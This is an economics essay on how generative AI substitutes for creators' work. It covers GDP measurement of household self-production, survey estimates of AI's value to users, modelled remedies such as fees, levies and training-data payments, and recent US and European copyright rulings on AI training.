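What gets counted is partly a matter of convention. Coyle's *Do-it-yourself digital* explains that GDP includes vegetables a family grows and eats, and the rent homeowners would otherwise pay, but excludes services people provide for themselves. It also excludes things like family photos that a household takes for its own use, so a generated birthday song wouldn't count. The official reasons are that such services have little effect on the rest of the economy or on tax revenue, and have no market price.

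Coyle repeats an example from Becker about barbers. Safety and electric razors let men shave at home, which saved them the time they had spent walking to the barber and waiting. Shaving became much more efficient, but the recorded productivity of barbershops didn't rise, because barbers were now mostly cutting hair.

In the twentieth century, businesses took over much of the work that families used to do, and the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1947 that this accounted for part of America's growth. Coyle argues that digital technology is now moving some of that work back to households, for example when people do their own banking and book their own travel. In Coyle's simple model of the British economy, market output falls by a fifth when people swap bought goods for home-made ones more readily (equivalent to raising the elasticity of substitution from about 1.8 to 2.5). Coyle warns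 that the figures only illustrate what could happen, since nobody has collected the data needed to measure the actual shift.

The effect is different when the buyer is a business. If a bubble tea shop pays a designer $500 for posters, statisticians add $500 to the designer's output and subtract it from the shop's, because the posters are an input to selling tea. If the owner makes the posters herself and sells as much tea as before, GDP doesn't directly change. Software that a company builds for its own long-term use counts as investment, while a subscription counts as an input. A company that switches from buying software to making it can therefore raise recorded GDP, even though a household that switches from buying to making can lower it.

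The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, which calculates American GDP, also publishes separate estimates of household production. According to Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, it made up 16 percent of a broader version of GDP in 2024 and 30 percent of a broader version of consumer spending. Both shares were slightly lower than in 2003. The estimates treat each household as a firm that sells services to itself at no profit:

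value = hours × wage + use of equipment + materials.

These figures would probably miss most self-production with AI. Their categories are childcare, care of adults, cooking, transport, household management, housework and shopping, with none for pictures, songs or software. They also leave out home computers, because people use them so much for leisure. And they value work by the hours it takes, so the value can fall when people get more efficient. If a poster used to take three hours at $20 an hour and now takes half an hour, its labour value drops from $60 to $10, even if the poster is just as good. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, warn that accounts based on labour will become less suitable as machines do more of the work at home.

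In *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) treat free online services as barter, in which people pay by watching advertisements, giving up personal data or looking at marketing. They estimate that counting the free content households use, including free AI, would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to real GDP growth between 2022 and 2025, up from 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. But they value a free service at what it costs to provide, so if someone uses a free chatbot to generate an $80 illustration, they count her share of the cost of running the chatbot, not the $80.

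Nakamura and colleagues also estimate that Americans posted $407 billion worth of amateur content online in 2025, which GDP leaves out. The estimate depends heavily on how an amateur's time is valued. For 2016, they calculate $113 billion if an hour is worth the free television people get in return for an hour of watching commercials, $1.5 trillion if it is worth the average wage, and $2.5 trillion if amateurs are as productive as professional programmers. Valuing the pictures and songs people generate for themselves would raise the same problem.

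### Asking people what they would accept to give up AI

Another approach is to ask people what AI is worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate the average payment people would need to give up AI. This should equal consumer surplus, because someone who gives up AI also stops paying for it. For example, if someone pays $20 a month for a subscription that is worth $50 a month to her, she should accept anything over $30.

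In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month. With about 115 million users, that comes to

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion a year,

up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports $183 billion for July 2026. The latest increase came from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly after March.

The average depends on a minority who value AI very highly. In March, half of users would have accepted about $11 or less to give up AI for a month, and if every user valued it at $11, the total would be only $16 billion. But 12 percent refused even $500. If AI is worth exactly $500 a month to each of them, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. The method doesn't count any value above $500, so the true average could be higher. It could also be lower, because nobody actually had to give up AI or got paid, which makes $500 easy to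 refuse. Questions about giving something up can also produce enormous answers, as Rob and Waldfogel found when they asked students about albums.

Nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for their jobs. Someone who refuses $200 to give up AI because she needs it at work is probably thinking of her earnings, not of savings on things she would have bought. The most common use was looking for information. About 36 percent used AI to make images, video or other media, and 54 percent used it for writing, but neither use was linked to placing a significantly higher value on AI once the researchers allowed for other differences. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the value of self-production.

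Payment records are a partial check on the survey. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found from the card transactions of 174 million American consumers that about 2.9 percent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. In the survey, a quarter of AI users had a paid subscription, which would be about 14 percent of working-age adults. Employer-paid subscriptions may explain much of the gap, but people who volunteer for online surveys may also be keener on AI than average.

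Many people use free versions of AI, so they may value it highly even if they spend little on it. Egan and colleagues found that customers are very sensitive to price and care much less about which AI service they use than about having one. The researchers expect competition to leave consumers with a large share of the benefits, unless one company's models become much better than the rest. This supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' conclusion that users gain far more than AI companies earn from them. But neither study subtracts what illustrators, writers and other sellers have lost, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that theirs "is not a full welfare analysis".

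The survey question can also miss gains to buyers. Suppose a researcher asks it of the 1,000 buyers in the running example when the illustration costs $50. The 625 who buy it don't use an image model, so they would give one up for nothing. The 375 who generate gain an average of $65 each. They would gain $50 each if they bought the illustration instead, so they would ask for an average of $15 to give up the model. The answers add up to $5,625, but buyers are $55,625 better off than before AI, and buyers and seller together are $13,125 worse off. The survey misses the price cut because the price would stay at $50 if only one person gave up AI.

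## Choosing a remedy and checking that it reaches new work

Most proposals for helping creators would have AI companies or their users pay them. Such a payment can replace lost income without leading to any new work. The test for every remedy is therefore whether it pays for future work or only for existing work.

Take the novelist whose next book would require $10,000 worth of her time and who expects to earn $7,000 from it. If an AI company pays her $3,000 for training on her last novel, she still loses $3,000 by writing the next one, so she doesn't write it. If the company instead promises her $3,000 for the right to train on the next one, she breaks even and can write it.

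Let A₁ be what a remedy pays her if she makes the new work, and A₀ what it pays her if she doesn't. She goes ahead when

R + M + (A₁ − A₀) ≥ F.

Only the difference between the two payments counts, along with any effect the remedy has on R by changing her sales or prices.

| Remedy | When it pays for new work |
|---|---|
| Copyright permission | A developer wants the new work enough to buy a licence |
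| Negotiated licence | The fee depends on future work as well as the archive |
| Levy | The fund pays for recent releases |
| Revenue sharing | A creator's share grows when she adds something new |
| Collective bargaining | The group divides the money according to new work |

Money for old work can still support new work a little. It may cover the novelist's rent while she writes, or lead her to expect similar payments in future. Some people also think AI companies owe creators for using their work, whether or not the money leads to new work, and the test can't settle that question.

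### A $10 fee on generated illustrations

In the running example, when full costs range from $0 to $40, the illustrator can earn only $22,500, so she doesn't make the illustration, which would cost her $25,000. Suppose a new law adds a $10 fee to each generated version. Full costs now range from $10 to $50 and reservation prices from $30 to $70, so at a price P she sells 25 × (70 − P) copies.

If the AI company keeps the fee, her income is 25 × P × (70 − P), which is highest at a price of $35. If she gets the fee, she earns another $10 from each person who generates, and her best price rises to $40.

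| | Price | Buyers who generate | Illustrator's income | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, so no illustration | – | 1,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| AI company keeps the fee | $35 | 125 | $30,625 | $65,313 | $72,188 |
| Illustrator gets the fee | $40 | 250 | $32,500 | $61,250 | $68,750 |

Either version of the fee covers the cost of the illustration. The fee helps the illustrator even when the AI company keeps it, because it makes the substitute more expensive. When she receives the fee, a customer who leaves still brings her $10, so she can charge more and accept losing more customers. Twice as many people then generate their own illustrations as when the AI company keeps the fee.

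In this example, buyers gain from the fee only because it leads the illustrator to make the illustration. If she had already finished it, she would have sold it at $30 without any fee, and buyers would have gained $71,250. The fee would then cost buyers about $5,900 if the AI company kept it, or $10,000 if she received it, without leading to any new work.

She must also receive the fee only if she makes the illustration. If she gets $10 for every generated version either way, she can do nothing and collect $10,000 from the 1,000 people who generate one. Making the illustration would leave her with a profit of only $7,500, so the payment would discourage the work it was meant to support.

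### Levies on blank tapes

Governments have charged fees like this before. In 1965 West Germany began requiring makers of recording equipment to pay for home taping, and many countries later added levies on blank cassettes and discs. A 1992 American law requires suppliers to pay 2 percent of the price of digital audio recorders and 3 percent of the price of blank digital audio media. The money goes into funds for record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers, and is divided largely by sales and airplay.

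This passes the test for a musician who expects her next song to be popular. It works less well for a pianist who loses customers to generated music, because the fund bases her share on her sales, which have fallen. A fund for AI could pay more for recent releases, but it would still need a way to set the payment for each one.

A levy also charges people who take nothing from anyone. Someone who stored their own recordings on a blank disc paid the same levy as someone who copied an album. In the previous section's example, 600 people who would never have bought the illustration gained $25 each from generating one. A $10 fee would cost them $6,000 in total, and a $30 fee would stop them from generating it.

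The American levy doesn't cover ordinary computers, which people soon used to copy music. In 1999 an appeals court held that it didn't cover a portable MP3 player either. A levy on AI subscriptions could similarly miss models that people run on their own computers.

### When a marketplace pays for training data

Luo and colleagues use their model of a content marketplace to study revenue sharing. The model has two creators, one of whom makes better work. The marketplace sets the same price for either creator's work and a separate price for versions that buyers generate with its AI.

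When the marketplace doesn't pay for training data, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover the cost of taking part. The AI would get worse without her work, so the marketplace keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to make some sales.

If the law requires that creators be paid a share of the AI's revenue, that share can cover a creator's costs even if nobody buys from her. The marketplace then no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' work and sends more buyers to the AI.

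The table restates one of the paper's numerical examples in dollars, for a market of 1,000 buyers. A work that perfectly matches the buyer's taste is worth $40 from the weaker creator, $70 from the stronger one and $55 from the AI. A mismatch reduces the value of a creator's work by up to $100. Creators receive 30 percent of the revenue from their own sales and, if the marketplace has to pay for training, they also split 30 percent of the AI's revenue equally.

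| | Training data unpaid | Training data paid |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's work | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI version | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Marketplace's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |
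| Buyers' gain | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total gain | $51,900 | $54,400 |

The AI is just as good and costs the same in both columns. Buyers are worse off because creators' work becomes more expensive, and because the marketplace charges those who switch to AI the full amount the AI version is worth to them.

A buyer whose taste is $30 away from the stronger creator's style values that creator's work at $40 and the AI version at $55. Without payment for training, she buys from the creator for $35.10 and comes out $4.90 ahead. With payment, she switches to AI and gains nothing, but total value rises by $15 because the AI version suits her better. Some other buyers switch even though the creator's work suits them better, and only 75 of the 150 people for whom it is the better match buy it. The gains from buyers like the first outweigh these losses.

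In the running example, the total gain was lower when the illustrator got the fee than when the AI company kept it, because her customers switched to a version that was worse for all of them. So the effect of extra displacement on the total gain depends on whether the people who switch get something better from AI.

These results rely on one marketplace setting all the prices, and on AI being fairly easy to prompt. If prompting takes enough effort, the weaker creator gets her customers back.

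The model also doesn't show that payment leads to new work, because both creators have already made their pictures. They decide only whether to stay on the site and whether to allow training. With equal sharing, the weaker creator can earn $7,100 for keeping old pictures on the site, and Luo and colleagues find that she can still be better off when her work contributes almost nothing to the AI. Paying by contribution would reward useful additions, but creators whose work adds little might then leave.

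### An intermediary that bargains for creators

*Market Design for AI* proposes an intermediary that negotiates with the AI company for all creators and divides the money according to what each one contributes. The intermediary is meant to correct the underpayment of original work, which arises in the paper because one powerful company buys everything. Its payments would combine a fixed amount with an amount for each unit of effort.

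A payment with two parts helps because the hourly rate determines how much the musician records and the fixed amount determines how she and the company share the gain. Without an intermediary, the company in the earlier example buys only two hours from the original musician and makes $100, and she comes out $50 ahead after her costs. If the intermediary arranges a rate of $100 an hour minus a fixed $125, she records four hours, which is the best amount, and receives $275. After costs of $200 she is $75 ahead, and the company, which gets $400 worth of recordings, makes $125.

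This passes the test, because the payment depends on how much new recording she does. But the paper assumes *full information*, meaning that the intermediary knows how much effort each creator puts in and how much the result adds. If the intermediary didn't know this, a musician could claim four hours for two hours of work, or pass off an imitation as original. The paper's analysis of the market over time assumes that the AI company can't tell imitations from original work. It also leaves out the possibility that the intermediary would put its own interests before its members'. The paper describes the proposal as a benchmark, not a finished policy.

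Belgium has a more practical version of collective bargaining. Under a 2022 law, authors and performers who have signed away their rights can still claim payment from streaming services through collecting societies, and press publishers can use a supervised procedure to negotiate with online services. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice considers both ideas acceptable in principle but thinks some rules for authors and performers violate EU law (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). He also says publishers and online services must remain free not to reach an agreement. That freedom could leave a small publisher with little bargaining power, since a large service can do without one newspaper more easily than the newspaper can do without the service.

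### When free training data helps and when it harms

In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Yang and Zhang (2024) ask when developers should pay for training data. In their model, each creator can make a work by hand, make it with AI, or make nothing. A developer uses work from the first period to improve its AI for the second, but only good handmade work improves it.

With the parameters from the paper's numerical examples, a good work is worth $100 to consumers. Its creator collects $60 if she made it by hand and $36 if she made it with AI, because AI work has weaker copyright protection. Handmade work costs $30 to make and AI work costs $5. Creators differ in how likely their handmade work is to be good. With a moderately good AI model, the most skilled 26 percent of creators work by hand. If the developer pays $10 for every good handmade work, that share rises to 39 percent.

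With a much better model (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1), nobody works by hand without payment, and the developer has no new work to learn from. A $10 payment would bring 18 percent of creators back to handmade work if the developer buys what they make.

Payment has much less effect if the developer has plenty of old work that it hasn't used. It then chooses at random between old and new, so a creator can expect to receive

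fee × works the developer wants ÷ (old works + new works).

If the developer wants 1,000 works from a pool of 99,000 old ones and 1,000 new ones, a $100 fee adds only $1 to the expected income from a new work. Almost all the money goes to existing work, and the fee makes improving the AI more expensive. Yang and Zhang show that in this case free use is best for the quality of the AI, creators' later income and total welfare.

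When unused old work runs out, free use can hold back the AI's development. But if the fee is very high, the developer buys nothing and creators are no better off than with free use. In the paper's numerical examples, a moderate fee works best. Yang and Zhang suggest that video models are closer to the first situation and text models to the second.

In this model, better AI benefits creators because it makes it cheaper for them to produce things to sell. A photographer whose customers generate their own pictures doesn't get that benefit, so the finding that creators gain from free use when old work is plentiful may not apply to her. The case for paying creators when new work is scarce is also weaker if developers can use synthetic data instead.

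### What American courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. To decide whether copying qualifies, courts consider its purpose, the kind of work, how much of the work someone copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The case settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received approval in July 2026.

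The settlement pays for books that Anthropic had already downloaded. An author gets the same amount whether or not she writes another book, so A₁ equals A₀. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy one copy of her next novel and train on it without paying her anything more.

Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about Meta's Llama models. Meta won, but Chhabria thought authors could win other cases by proving market dilution. The argument is that copying books to train a model harms the market for those books, because people use the model to produce many competing books that reduce sales of the originals, even though they copy none of them. Chhabria wrote that dilution could reduce the incentive to write romance or spy novels, but that the authors suing Meta had presented no meaningful evidence of it.

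Alsup rejected much the same argument. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Copyright has never protected a novelist from rivals who write their own novels. Supporters of the dilution argument reply that a model's output can compete at this scale only because the developer copied the books first.

Even with good evidence of dilution, a court would have to decide whether to compare the model with one trained without a single author's books or with one trained without any books. Suppose a model trained on a million books reduces sales of romance novels by 20 percent. It would probably do nearly as much damage without one author's ten books, so she could hardly show that copying hers made a difference, though it might do none without any of the million. The book studies discussed earlier can help show that revenue per book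 fell, but they don't measure how much training on particular books contributed.

In the next major decision, in September 2026, a federal appeals court held that the AI company Ross had infringed copyright (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to train a legal search engine that it advertised as a rival to Westlaw. The search engine didn't generate new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

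Music publishers are also suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. The judge seemed open to the company's fair-use defence at one hearing (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) but called its arguments "slippery" at another (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). A California judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers revise and refile them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). American courts have not settled whether training a generative model requires permission.

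### What European courts have decided

Two lower courts reached different results in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that an image model from Stability AI was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The results differ partly because the facts differed, as the lyrics could be recovered from OpenAI's models almost word for word.

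The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns a Hungarian publisher whose articles Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly used in its answers. In a non-binding opinion in November 2026, the Court's adviser, Szpunar, argued that the EU's exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, generally covers AI training (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026; summarised in Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Developers would still need lawful access to the material and couldn't take it from obvious pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026).

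Szpunar is stricter about chatbots that retrieve a news article and retell it. Anyone may repeat the facts, but an answer can infringe the publisher's rights if it recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that a reader no longer needs the original. This rule could protect income from new articles, since people often ask chatbots about recent news. It does little for an illustrator whose customers generate pictures that don't resemble hers.

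Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. If they can't, a right to refuse may bring them little money.

### What licences pay for

Some developers already pay for material, although most keep the terms private and many of the published figures are old. Yang and Zhang report that OpenAI offered news publishers $1 million to $5 million a year. Its deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer covered both archives and new stories. A larger agreement with News Corp in 2024 was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. That is about $50 million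 a year, or half a percent of News Corp's annual revenue of around $10 billion.

Book deals have been smaller and more clearly about old work. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title for a three-year licence to train on nonfiction books it had already published. Such an offer doesn't affect whether an author's next book is worth writing unless she expects a similar offer for that book.

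Payment can also be a share of revenue. The stock-photo company Shutterstock has a fund for contributors whose images it uses in AI training, and Luo and colleagues based their payment rule on that fund.

A deal that includes new stories doesn't necessarily pay for more of them. If a newspaper gets $2 million a year however much it publishes, publishing one more investigation earns it nothing extra from the licence. It may still publish more than it otherwise would, because it needs something new to offer when the contract comes up for renewal. A payment for each new article would encourage more articles, including bad ones, so the developer would also have to check their quality.

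### Open training or permission

The case for open training starts with the difficulty of getting permission, since a developer might need to find the owners of millions of works and agree on a price with each. In *The Battle for Data*, which Meta funded, Biga (2026) argues that countries with restrictive rules will lose the chance to develop AI that understands their own languages and cultures. Biga prefers the EU's approach, which lets developers use material unless its owner objects, and points out that copyright would still apply to what the AI generates.

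Supporters of requiring permission reply that a licensing market already exists. In a brief for a New York court hearing cases against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that courts should count lost licensing income as harm. It also argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Requiring permission also gives creators some control, which seems to matter to the Unsplash photographers who uploaded less after the site released their pictures for training.

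The economic case for open training is strong for work that already exists, since charging for that work can't increase its supply. The case for payment is stronger for new work, especially if developers are running out of useful material. A government could therefore let developers train for free on anything published before a certain date and require payment for anything published later.

However, if a government makes old work free once, creators may expect it to do the same with their new work once that work is old too, and so put less value on promises of payment. Setting a fixed period in advance, such as five years of payment for each new work, would make the promise more believable.

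Payment for training also can't replace most lost sales. A developer won't pay more for a drawing than it adds to the model, however many customers the illustrator has lost. A drawing much like a thousand others may add nothing, even though buyers would have paid $22,500 for it. The $10 fee on generated versions would help the illustrator whether or not a model could learn anything from the drawing, but it would also raise costs for people who were never going to buy from her.

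A government could test a remedy by introducing it for some kinds of work before others and comparing how many new works people make in each. The opera study used a similar difference in timing between Italian states. Researchers would have to examine the new works as well as count them, because a payment for each new release would attract people who upload old songs under new titles or generate thousands of tracks to collect the money.
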